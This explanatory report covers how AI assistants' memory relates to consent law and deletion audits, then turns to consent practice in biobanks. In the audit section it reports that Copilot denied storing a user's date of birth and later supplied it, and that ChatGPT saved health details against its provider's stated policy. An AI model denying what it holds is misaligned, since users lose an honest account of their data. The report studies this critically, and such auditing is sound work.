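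The United States also has a rule about asking again, though it comes from enforcement. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented the data out. The settlement required it to get opt-in consent before applying such a change to information it already held. The FTC warned AI companies about such changes in 2024. The principle would help Ana if an assistant's provider broke an earlier promise about her chats, but not if the original policy had been vague enough to permit any use.

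New York and California now have laws on companion chatbots, but neither law, as passed in 2025, requires a company to ask before its chatbot remembers someone. Yet memory is much of what brings a product under these laws. New York's defines an AI companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones, and California's covers chatbots able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The duties they impose concern suicide and self-harm, and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, and California has a similar rule for users the company knows to be minors.

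### What regulators have done so far

The Replika case is the closest any European regulator has come to ruling on the legal grounds for a chatbot that remembers its users. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the app in Italy in February 2023, suspended the block that June on conditions, and fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. Luka has appealed.

The Garante found Luka's privacy policy too vague. The version in force in February 2023 stated that Luka processed data where this was necessary for the service, where users had consented, or where the law otherwise authorised it. The policy did not link these grounds to particular operations, so nobody could assess whether they were suitable. The Garante also faulted it for not giving a precise storage period. Luka had told the regulator that it kept chat data long enough to ensure "a seamless conversation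 experience", which for a companion with a memory could mean indefinitely. By the time of the decision, Luka had rewritten the policy to give a ground for each activity, but it still gave no specific storage period. The Garante left the harder question of whether contract and legitimate interests can support such a service to a separate investigation.

OpenAI's case also ended without an answer. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly for not identifying a legal ground for training its models before it began. In March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on jurisdiction, without ruling on the question of legal grounds. A company with a main establishment in the EU deals with a single lead regulator, and the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before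 the fine. The Garante argued that the rule didn't cover violations already completed by then, but the court held that pending cases should transfer if no final decision exists. The Irish regulator would now normally lead on a complaint about ChatGPT's memory from anywhere in the EU.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before the court published its reasons, noted that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It also noted that the Garante's temporary ban in 2023 had worked faster than any fine. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training.

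The third Italian case involved Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000* lists Article 25(2) among the articles the company breached, but not Article 6, which contains the legal grounds for processing data. Article 25(2) requires a company to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose, and it could become the most direct challenge to memory that is on by default. But companies define their own purposes, and memory is mostly unnecessary for "answering questions" but necessary almost by definition for "personalised answers". The published accounts of the case mention poor notices and weak protection of minors, but not memory.

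Regulators have been much tougher where the law leaves no alternative to consent. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta €805 million because Facebook's Android app had gone through Italian users' photos and videos "without obtaining specific consent", as AFP's *Italy fines Meta $880 mn over photo privacy* (2026) reported. According to Panetta's *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, the case shows that regulators can enforce the ePrivacy rules in their own right. Those rules, best known for cookie banners, require a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless a service the person requested strictly needs it. They would cover an assistant that browsed a phone's photo library to learn about its owner, but they don't cover an assistant's memory when it is stored on the company's servers, as it normally is.

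Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published the most detailed official guidance that explicitly covers memory. Issued in February 2026, it concerns AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* describes how the guidance applies GDPR duties to agents' features, including memory, and notes that the UK regulator had published a similar analysis earlier. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that the AEPD expects organisations to know what personal data an agent's memories and logs contain, so that people can exercise their rights over that data. The AEPD also recommends keeping memories in separate compartments, and Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* suggests that businesses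 include this safeguard in a compliance checklist.

Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes from the AEPD's guidance that adding an agent which can consult memory will often change the processing enough to warrant reassessing an organisation's compliance. If a company relies on consent, the reassessment could well lead it to ask the user again. If it relies on legitimate interests, it would have to weigh her interests again, but it need not tell her unless the purpose or the information she was given has changed.

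## Can users see and undo what an assistant remembers?

Legal rights to see and delete personal data, and the settings that companies offer voluntarily, help users only if they can find what an assistant holds about them and delete it. Researchers have tested how well these rights and settings work, using records donated by real people and accounts set up for invented ones. Most of this research concerns ChatGPT, which has the most users and lets them download a full record of their conversations.

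### What ChatGPT had written down

A downloaded record contains each saved memory and the message that prompted it, so a researcher can compare what a user typed with what ChatGPT kept. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested their data under the GDPR and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them and none about the other 15.

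Jarin and colleagues took their figures from this study. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without being asked, and 28% contained personal data. About 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, most often health data. ChatGPT had saved health information about some 35% of participants, although OpenAI stated in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asked. Just over half of the memories (52%) described a state of mind, usually a wish or a goal.

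Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save". This would miss a request such as "from now on, call me Sam", so users probably requested somewhat more than 4% of the memories. The language model GPT-4o labelled the memories' contents. Its labels matched two researchers' hand labels on samples 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% for personal data, so the 52% figure is more reliable than the 28%. The study covers only saved memories, not what ChatGPT drew from past chats.

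Most of the memories were accurate. GPT-4o compared them with the user's conversation and earlier memories, and rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the 9% may have come from files that users had uploaded, which GPT-4o couldn't see.

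Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found a similar pattern in a larger set of donations. Of more than 1,200 exported accounts, 766 contained saved memories, with 12,112 entries in total. About 65% of the entries recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. However, 703 entries (5.8%) identified people other than the user, with details such as children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such entry. The people described, like Ana's sister, have no way of knowing that the entries exist. Another 23 entries were medical records, some with the names and doses of drugs. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and the whole analysis took a few hours. Garimella calls it a first pass and warns that the results may contain errors.

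Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, appear to have used the same donations, since they also found exactly 766 users with saved memories. Their donors lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They counted 7,051 entries rather than 12,112, probably because they grouped memories by conversation. They searched for phrases resembling "remember this" in several languages and concluded that users had requested 4.6% of the entries. Garimella reports 0.6% but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. The percentage depends on the method, but in all three counts more than 95% of memories were unrequested.

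Zaman and Hoque also report health information in 41% of entries, though most of it was background such as age, gender or occupation. Fewer than 4% of all entries concerned symptoms or stigmatised conditions such as mental illness. For Ana, the wording of those entries matters more than their number, because a temporary complaint could become a line such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough", with nothing to show when it was true. She mentioned her illness in March to explain one missed visit, and in November the assistant could still treat it as current.

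### What the memory page leaves out

Ana might notice a "Memory updated" label when ChatGPT saves something, but in Zaman and Hoque's tests the label didn't appear every time. She can also check by opening the assistant's memory page, asking it what it remembers about her in general, or asking about one particular thing.

To test what an assistant remembers, a researcher needs to know exactly what the user has told it. For the FORGETMENOT audit, Jarin and colleagues therefore invented two people and gave each of them 83 personal facts about their health, money, family, work and other subjects. They chose unlikely values, so an assistant that produced the right one had almost certainly stored it rather than guessed. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The invented people revealed the facts while asking for help with everyday tasks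 such as emails and leases, and never asked the assistants to remember anything. The auditors then deleted the chat history but left the saved memories, and checked which facts each assistant could still produce.

On average, questions about particular facts ("Do you remember my...?") recovered 21 percentage points more of the 83 facts than the memory page displayed. ChatGPT's page displayed 33 facts, while specific questions recovered 59. The most natural question, asking in general what ChatGPT remembered, recovered only 26.

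The assistants varied widely around that average. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the facts on their memory pages, though specific questions recovered 25 from Gemini and 29 from Copilot. Claude's memory page and the specific questions each revealed 21 facts, so the gap was zero, but all the methods together found 26, so the page still missed five. Claude had also kept far less than ChatGPT, which held at least 67 of the 83 facts, and a short list is easier to display in full. Gemini's result may already be out of date, because in November Google gave users new controls for viewing and editing its memory.

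Some of the facts missing from the memory pages may have come from deleted chats that the companies had not yet finished removing, rather than from a hidden store of memories. Either way, the assistant can still use information that the user can't see on its memory page.

OpenAI's help page says that the memory summary may be incomplete. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too. The audit therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, but it does show how much the summary can leave out.

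This limits what Ana can discover, because she can only ask specific questions about things she already suspects. She could ask whether ChatGPT remembers her illness, but it probably wouldn't occur to her to ask whether it has recorded her as someone who looks for reassurance.

### What is left after deletion

The auditors next deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, using each assistant's own menus. They waited 48 hours and asked their questions again. The table shows Jarin and colleagues' results before and after this deletion.

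| Assistant | Facts on the memory page | Facts recovered by specific questions | Specific questions still revealing a fact after full deletion | Average of all tests after full deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

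The two middle columns aren't directly comparable, because one counts facts that came up at least once and the other counts answers. The last column also includes tests where the auditors used craftier wording to get facts into memory or out of it.

The facts recovered from ChatGPT included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa, drug use and an estrangement from parents, which an assistant would not normally guess. Copilot's results are the strangest. With the chats deleted but the saved memories in place, it revealed a fact in 24.8% of answers to specific questions, and deleting the saved memories lowered this only to 23.8%. But in the tests with craftier wording, the same deletion cut the rate from 33.3% to 1.9%.

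The audit can't explain that difference because it used only two invented people. Jarin and colleagues collected thousands of answers, but if a deletion fails on one account, all 83 facts on it may survive together, so the evidence is closer to a handful of trials per assistant than to thousands. The audit can't establish the failure rate for real users, and the order of the assistants in the table could well change with different accounts. Each invented person also shared 83 facts in about 13 conversations, and few people tell an assistant that much that quickly.

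Even with only two people, the audit shows that deletion can fail. The auditors knew exactly what each account had contained and followed the deletion steps, but some of the information was still available two days later. Their scoring also looks sound, because the model's grades matched those of human graders on 99% of a sample of 500.

The auditors' two-day wait may have been too short. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and it allows 30 days for clearing what it derived from past chats. The Gemini results could also reflect a delay. The auditors didn't have the option to delete all of Gemini's memories, so they could only delete its chats. After one such deletion, specific questions still revealed facts in 10.3% of answers, and in the later test the rate was zero. Jarin and colleagues didn't test again after a month, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT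 would have cleared its remaining facts by then. A delay would be much less serious than permanent retention, but a user who sees a deleted fact come up two days later can't tell which it is.

Even when deletion works as intended, it may remove less than the user expects. A saved memory and the chat it came from have to be deleted separately, and "Don't mention this again" deletes neither. According to OpenAI, switching memory off also doesn't delete old chats, so if the user switches it back on, ChatGPT may make new memories from them.

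### What users think memory does

Interviews suggest that many users don't understand how an assistant's memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students in their twenties, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others believed that their chats went into the model's training data. A third group, often with some technical knowledge, said the assistant summarised conversations or picked out points to keep, which is roughly right. The rest said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

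Someone who wrongly thinks an assistant forgets everything when the window closes may tell it more than they otherwise would. Someone who confuses memory with training may fear that their private details will turn up in a stranger's chat, and may see no point in deleting anything. Most interviewees also used assistants such as Kimi, which may have worked differently at the time, so some of these beliefs may have been correct for those products.

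Better-informed users did not necessarily trust the controls either. One interviewee knew how to delete a memory but was "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database", and the FORGETMENOT audit partly supports that suspicion. Another had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Zhang and colleagues also found that people worried about what an assistant might infer about them but had no way to deal with it.

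Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They had misunderstood its memory, so what they had accepted was not quite what they had. They tended to think the memory was accurate and never forgot anything, but it drops many details, and Dash and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of what it keeps has little basis in what the user said.

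People who depend on an assistant have more reason to care what it remembers, but they may not know what it has saved. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, many of them experienced with technology, for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. Seven welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability repeatedly. But one had never checked what ChatGPT had saved, and another learned during the interview that assistants have a memory.

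Participants who noticed a problem didn't always fix it. One had told an assistant that caregivers set things out in the morning. Now, whenever it recommends a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting it and scrolls past the line. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had listed them as working for organisations they had only researched, and now checks and corrects its memory.

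These three studies included interviews with 50 people in total, so they can't show how common any of this is. They do show that people may leave a permission unchanged even when they aren't content with it. To the company, Taheri and colleagues' participant who scrolls past the bottle cap looks the same as someone who is happy with the feature.

### Making ChatGPT forget an illness

Suppose Ana decides that ChatGPT should forget her illness. She would have to check every place where OpenAI says a remembered fact can be stored.

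1. She opens Settings, then Personalization, then Memory, and reads the summary. She also reads the list of saved memories if her account offers one.
2. She asks ChatGPT about the illness by name, since neither the summary nor a general question is sure to reveal it. She should ask in a temporary chat, with the option to use existing memories switched on. An ordinary chat would leave her with one more conversation that mentions the illness.
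3. She deletes the illness from the summary and from the saved memories. If a single entry covers both the illness and the quarrel with her sister, and she wants to keep the part about the quarrel, she has to rewrite the entry.
4. She deletes the conversation in which she wrote the letter in March. This also deletes the drafts, so she should copy anything she wants to keep.
5. She searches her other conversations, including archived ones, for further mentions. The message to her manager might have explained an absence, for instance.
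6. She checks the files in her ChatGPT library and the custom instructions in which she told it how to respond to her.
7. If she has connected Gmail, her sister's reply may be there, hoping that she feels better. She can delete the email or disconnect the account. Disconnecting doesn't delete conversations in which ChatGPT has already used the email, so she has to find those as well.
8. She waits, and then repeats the second step. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

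A quicker option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes what the summary shows and switches memory off. Ana would lose everything useful that ChatGPT had remembered, but the letter would still be in her chat history. If she turned memory back on in January, ChatGPT could learn about the illness from the letter.

Ana got the illness into memory with half a sentence, but removing it could easily take an evening. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but that rule wouldn't help her because OpenAI doesn't rely on consent as its legal basis for memory.

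Conclusions that ChatGPT draws from Ana's illness are harder to remove than mentions of the illness. Suppose it had inferred that she prefers short days when she travels. Searching for the illness wouldn't find that memory because it doesn't mention being ill, and Ana might take it for a harmless preference and leave it. If she had left model training on, OpenAI may already have used the letter to improve its models, and deleting the conversation wouldn't reverse that.

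Ana also can't be certain that she has succeeded. If she asks about the illness in December and ChatGPT replies that it has no record of it, that is a good sign but not proof. In one of Jarin and colleagues' tests, Copilot denied having stored a user's date of birth, then supplied it in answer to a different request.

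## What did biobanks learn from consent that can be revised?

Biobanks store samples and health records for many different studies, so they faced the problem of open-ended permission years before AI assistants could remember their users. UK Biobank, one of the largest, recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. Participants gave samples, described their habits and let the organisation follow their medical records from then on.

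In ordinary medical research, researchers ask people to agree to one study. Someone who joins a treadmill exercise trial can hear beforehand what the researchers will do and what might go wrong, such as an injury or an infection after a biopsy. In *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) explain why this doesn't work for a biobank. Staff collect samples before scientists have thought of most of the studies, keep them for years or decades, and may release them for new projects hundreds of times a year. UK Biobank acknowledges in its ethics framework, quoted in *Consent and its discontents*, that "it will be impossible to anticipate all future research uses".

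The risks are different too, because research on a sample can hardly injure the donor once it has been taken. The donor still risks having private information leak, or having the sample used for research they find objectionable. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that both risks depend more on how well the biobank is run than on the details of any one study.

A biobank could ask its donors for consent again before every study. That costs money, and donors who have moved away or don't reply drop out of the data, which can skew the results. Repeated requests may also tire the donors who do reply. Most biobanks have therefore settled for broad consent, and a few have tried dynamic consent.

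### A consent form with a login

The longest-running example of dynamic consent in a whole population is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study. It looks for genetic and other causes of chronic disease in 13,393 adults in the Val Venosta, a rural, mostly German-speaking valley in northern Italy. Italy's 2003 privacy code required specific consent, and fresh consent for new studies. The team thought that asking everyone again each time would cost too much, but that broad consent would be wrong for people handing over their genetic data, psychiatric history and details of their drinking and drug use.

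Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, describe the system they have used since 2011. A participant goes through it roughly like this:

1. Before the visit, the person receives an invitation letter, a brochure and a one-page summary.
2. At the study centre they watch a film and can put questions to an assistant who speaks the local dialect. The film replaced a talk about six months after the study began, and cut the assistants' explaining time from about 20 minutes to five. The assistants noticed that people then asked fewer and more pointed questions.
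3. The person answers about a dozen questions on a screen. Some require a yes, such as the one about storing samples in the biobank. If somebody says no, an assistant explains why the study needs it, and a person who still says no can't take part. This also catches people who misunderstood the question.
4. Other questions leave the person free to choose. They cover sharing data with outside scientists, further contact, what should happen to the samples after death or loss of capacity, and which personal results the person wants to hear about.
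5. Afterwards, the person can log in to a private page called MyCHRIS, or telephone the centre, to look at these choices and change them. Anyone who wants to leave altogether contacts the centre.
6. The team keeps in touch through newsletters and public meetings, and asks for consent again when it starts a sub-study or changes what it collects.

CHRIS is therefore less different from broad consent than its name suggests. Participants agree to research in whole areas, namely heart, brain, metabolic and cancer research, and they don't approve individual projects. They get detailed rules about who may use the data, plus the free choices in the fourth step. Nearly everyone made those choices generously when they enrolled:

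| Choice | Answers at enrolment |
| --- | --- |
| Share coded data with research partners, under a binding agreement | 99.7% yes |
| Share coded data through databases open to other scientists | 98.6% yes |
| Contact me again with information or about new studies | 99.7% yes |
| If I die or lose capacity | 86% keep using everything, 9% make it anonymous, 5% destroy it |

In 2020 the team used the platform to quickly contact more than four thousand people and ask them to join a study of COVID-19, a disease unknown when the last participants enrolled in 2018. The team also changed the consent form. When it began to invite people to studies because of their particular genes, it asked participants how they wanted to hear about individual results. Participants wanted to decide for themselves, so the follow-up form describes four types of result, each with a genetic disease as an example, and asks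 about each type.

An Australian platform called CTRL (for "control") goes further than CHRIS by turning each person's choices into standard codes that computers can read. Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021, *‘CTRL’*) based its questions on an international set of codes for how scientists may use genomic data. Researchers normally attach such codes to a whole group's data, but with CTRL, one donor's refusal of commercial use could in principle stay attached to that donor's data wherever it goes.

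### Three consent forms in Houston

CHRIS can't show whether offering tiers changes what people agree to, since everybody got the same form. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston tested this in a randomised trial, *To share or not to share* (2011). They recruited 323 adults who were joining one of six genome studies, and gave each person one of three consent forms. The forms differed in what they allowed people to decide about their genomic data, as D’Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015), in *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, spell out:

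- The *traditional* form (110 people) offered public release and no alternative. Public release means putting the data in a database that anybody can open.
- The *binary* form (103 people) offered public release or no release.
- The *tiered* form (110 people) added a middle option, restricted release, which puts the data in a database with controlled access.

At a follow-up visit, the researchers went through all three consent forms with every participant and let them choose again from all the options. Before this debriefing, 83.9% of participants had chosen public release. Afterwards, 53.1% chose public release, 33.1% chose restricted release, and 13.7% didn't want their data shared.

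The debriefing gave people information and new options at the same time, so either could explain the overall fall of 31 percentage points in public release. Some of the fall is clearly due to the options, because the 110 people who enrolled on the traditional form all counted as choosing public release when the form offered nothing else. Without them, about three quarters of participants had chosen public release at the start, compared with 83.9% overall. The middle option was new to everyone on the traditional and binary forms, or about two thirds of participants, and a third of all participants ended up choosing it. A few may have chosen it just because it was in the middle.

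Another project in Texas gives a rough idea of what people choose when both options are available from the start. Members of the Texas Cancer Research Biobank had to accept restricted release to take part, and could add public release. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that 122 of the 194 people offered this choice, or 63%, added public release. The biobank's researchers then taught 37 of those who had chosen public release about the risks, tested their understanding and asked them again. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data* reports that most kept their choice.

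If Baylor's participants had behaved like the cancer patients, new options would explain the drop from 84% to 63%, about two thirds of the total fall, and information would explain the rest. That estimate is rough, because people with cancer may be keener than others to see their data used, and the 37 had already chosen the most open option. When a researcher goes carefully through ways of sharing less, as in a debriefing, people may also well conclude that there is something to worry about. Still, the other evidence also suggests that having more options makes people less willing to share. In focus groups that Baylor researchers held before publishing the trial, people preferred having several options but were more likely to agree to public release when they had fewer.

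A high rate of agreement on a consent form with only one option is weak evidence of what people want. Some who agreed would have preferred to give narrower permission, but gave broad permission because they wanted to be in the study.

A biobank may not need tiered consent to attract donors. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 13,000 patients from 11 American healthcare systems in the eMERGE network, which links genetic research to medical records. Each person read about one of three imaginary biobanks, which had either tiered consent with controlled data sharing, broad consent with controlled sharing, or broad consent with open sharing. About 66% said they would join, and the figure didn't differ between the three, although the researchers had expected the stricter arrangements to appeal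 to more people.

Only 15.8% of invited patients completed the survey, and saying you would join a hypothetical biobank is easier than giving blood. But the Baylor trial found a similar result with real decisions, where just one participant turned down a genome study over data sharing. Tiers seem to have little effect on whether people join but a large effect on what they permit.

### Better forms, and a strange delay

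Researchers have also tried improving the explanation without changing the choice. Golembiewski, Mainous and colleagues (2021), in *An Electronic Tool to Support Patient-Centered Broad Consent*, asked 734 patients in the waiting rooms of four Florida clinics to make a real decision about whether to let researchers use their health records in future, unspecified studies. Each patient got one of three versions of the consent form on a tablet. The standard version had the information that federal law requires. The interactive version had the same text, with links from key terms to definitions and examples of studies. The third added facts about research rules, data protection and researchers' training to the interactive version.

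About 94% agreed whichever version they saw. Immediately afterwards and a week later, the three groups were about equally satisfied with their decision and thought they understood it about equally well. At six months, the groups differed in how well they thought they understood it, with average ratings of 57.6 out of 100 for the standard form, 72.3 for the interactive form and 89.6 for the third version.

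It is hard to see why a few minutes with a tablet would make no difference after a week but a large one after six months. Better forms may slow forgetting, which would explain why understanding fell in the standard group but not why satisfaction rose in the third group. About 30% of the patients had dropped out by six months, although Golembiewski and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which may differ from their actual understanding. A short test of facts gives some support, since scores in the third group rose from 3.6 to 5.2 out of 6 within a week and stayed there. The trial is a reasonable argument for adding links and plain facts about safeguards, but it concerns a single consent to broad use, with no tiers to choose from.

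### Twenty-two people out of 13,393

Participants in CHRIS could change their consent choices, but only 22 of 13,393 (about one in 600) did between 2011 and 2018. They most often changed whether they wanted to hear about findings relevant to their health (14 changes), followed by what should happen after death or incapacity (8). Half the changes came within 18 days of enrolment, but one person made a change more than five and a half years after enrolling.

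Mascalzoni and colleagues still think the option is worth having, and cite a survey of donors to another large DNA biobank that seems to show people often change their minds. The survey asked donors again whether their next of kin could have access to their samples after their death, a choice they had first made at enrolment. Of the 1,164 who replied, 40% gave an answer inconsistent with their original one. Among these, 94% had restricted access at enrolment and were now comfortable with wider access.

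The 0.16% and 40% figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. CHRIS counted people who logged in or telephoned of their own accord to change something, while the survey asked every donor who replied. If the second biobank had set up a website and waited, it might also have heard from only a few donors. Almost everybody in CHRIS had already agreed to share data, so very few people could become more permissive, and almost all the changes in the survey were in that direction. People in CHRIS also changed their settings on purpose, whereas a donor may have given inconsistent answers in the survey only because they misread a question.

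The simplest explanation for the 22 is that people were content, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a 2014 survey, CHRIS participants endorsed the study and said they valued being able to change their choices. But in the survey about next of kin, many donors gave quite different answers when asked again, which contentment alone wouldn't explain.

People also forget, and they can't revise a choice they don't remember making. In a Swedish study that D'Abramo and colleagues reviewed, 64.5% of 930 donors knew they had agreed to give a blood sample, and only 31.6% believed they could withdraw. In an American one, more than a quarter of participants didn't remember signing a consent form for a genomic study, and 54% couldn't correctly say who they had agreed to share their data with. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* found that 87% of donors at a Canadian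 hospital recalled agreeing to give biological material, but only 20% recalled that drug companies might use it. CHRIS sent newsletters and reminders, so its participants probably remembered more than most, but nobody has shown that they all knew about the settings page.

For *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, Wallace and Miola (2021) held small discussion groups with members of EXCEED, a health study of over 10,000 people in and around Leicester. The research team had expected enthusiasm for a dynamic consent website, but participants saw no strong need for one because they trusted the researchers. They did like parts of the idea, such as updating their address and choosing how far to withdraw. When asked what she had agreed to, one participant said "I probably couldn't tell you at the moment". She didn't mind having forgotten, but would have welcomed a reminder. All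 of the participants belonged to EXCEED's own engagement group, and some people who trust researchers less may have left or never joined.

The last possibility is that the original record was wrong. *NIH researchers find many people want secondary genomic findings after initially refusing*, from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, describes a group of people who had declined to hear about *secondary findings*, genetic results about treatable or preventable diseases. About half changed their minds after getting fuller information. But the information may not explain all of that change, because nearly three quarters of those who changed their minds believed they had said yes in the first place, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study analyzes individuals’ stance on secondary genomic findings* (2021). The group numbered 165, so for about 60 people the form recorded a refusal that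 they didn't recall and may never have intended.

Random mistakes of this kind are unlikely to explain the results of the next-of-kin survey on their own. If every inconsistent answer were a slip, and donors were equally likely to slip whichever answer they had given at enrolment, then 94% of the slips could start from the restrictive answer only if about 94% of donors had chosen it. A 40% slip rate would also mean that donors were answering almost at random. A confusing question at enrolment could still produce such a one-sided result, if many people ticked the restrictive box without meaning to.

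The newest figures come from Australia and show what happens with and without a prompt. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analysed the choices of 18,212 people who had enrolled as couples to learn their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. They had the option of answering ten questions about future research, such as whether universities, governments or companies could use their samples and data. Anyone who skipped the questions was covered by a broad consent given on another page.

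Overall, 23.5% answered the questions. For most people, the questions were on a page listed as an optional dashboard item below the link to their results, and 22.6% of those who enrolled that way without help made any choices. The large majority of the rest never opened the page. A group of 86 people, most of whom had technical trouble with the website, enrolled through a different system that took them through each page in turn. The questions were still optional, and 87.2% answered them. People weren't randomly assigned to the two systems and the second group was small, but the gap is so large that the layout was probably the main cause. As Haas and colleagues conclude, the broad consent of the three quarters who didn't answer wasn't necessarily an active preference.

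Among people who answered, about 78% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 33.7% would let companies do so. These people don't seem to have been unusually worried. In a pilot group of 132 who enrolled with staff beside them, everyone answered, and they said yes about as often as the other respondents (69.3% of answers against 65.8%). It therefore seems likely that many people covered by broad consent would have refused commercial use if they had seen the questions.

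Of the 4,081 people who had made choices through the website, 272 (6.7%) later changed at least one. That is about forty times the CHRIS rate, but 60.6% of the changes came within the first hour, when people were probably still going through the page. The most common change was from "unsure" to "yes". Later changes clustered around events. Forty-two people changed their answers in the week after receiving their genetic results, and 43 did so after an email warned that the website would close and their choices would become final. A large data breach at a telecoms company in September 2022 had no visible effect, and one at a health insurer the next month led one person to make five answers more restrictive.

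These figures suggest that people revise their choices mostly to correct what they have just entered, and later when something reminds them that they can. The CHRIS figure fits that pattern. It probably reflects a good deal of contentment, but researchers who wait for participants to come forward can't tell those who are content from those who have forgotten, and shouldn't count the silence of either group as renewed consent.

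### Ask about each study, or ask once and keep people informed?

Ethicists disagree about whether donors need revisable choices. Supporters of dynamic consent mainly argue that broad consent leaves people too poorly informed about what they are agreeing to and gives them too little control over what happens afterwards. Critics reply that, on both points, supporters expect too much of donors and overlook the people who run the biobank.

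Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, first dispute the claim that broad consent can never be informed enough. Uninformed consent isn't valid, so if the claim were true, researchers would have to turn away a donor who fully understands that the future uses are open and wants to agree to them all. Dynamic consent would then be an obligation for donors, which is a strange way to respect their autonomy. Bruns and Winkler also distinguish telling donors about a study from asking them to approve it. A biobank could tell donors about every new use and let those who object withdraw, without asking anyone for a new decision.

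They argue that respecting someone's autonomy doesn't require acting on every choice a website lets them make. For example, someone who refuses a study because they misread its title has hardly made an autonomous choice.

Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that consent to each study tells donors about that study, while the main risks to them, such as a leak, come from the biobank's own rules and security. Donors would therefore learn more that matters from a good account of how the biobank works. They favour what they call "deep" broad consent, which adds strong ethical review and continuing communication to the one-time permission. They also doubt that tiered consent works as intended, because research seldom falls neatly into categories such as public and private. For example, a donor who rules out commercial use may have a view about a university project with a drug company as a partner, but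 the form has no place to record it.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to CHRIS, because Bruns and Winkler use "dynamic consent" for a model in which researchers ask about each new study, while CHRIS participants consent to broad areas of research. Mascalzoni and colleagues say that critics have misunderstood how the model works in practice, and that participants choose within limits set by a strong system of oversight. Bruns and Winkler don't object to online platforms that keep donors informed. Despite using the term differently, both sides support oversight, regular communication and letting people leave.

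Biobanks still differ over whether a donor should have any option between staying and leaving. Under broad consent, someone who comes to dislike one kind of use must either accept it or withdraw completely. In CHRIS, that person can stop sharing with outside institutions and stay in the study, so the researchers can keep using their data internally. This seems to be the best argument for tiers, and it doesn't depend on many people using them. The 13.5% who limited what happens to their samples after death show that some people want an option in between. Mikkelsen and colleagues are right that the categories will sometimes be fuzzy, but that is a reason to offer few of them and define them well.

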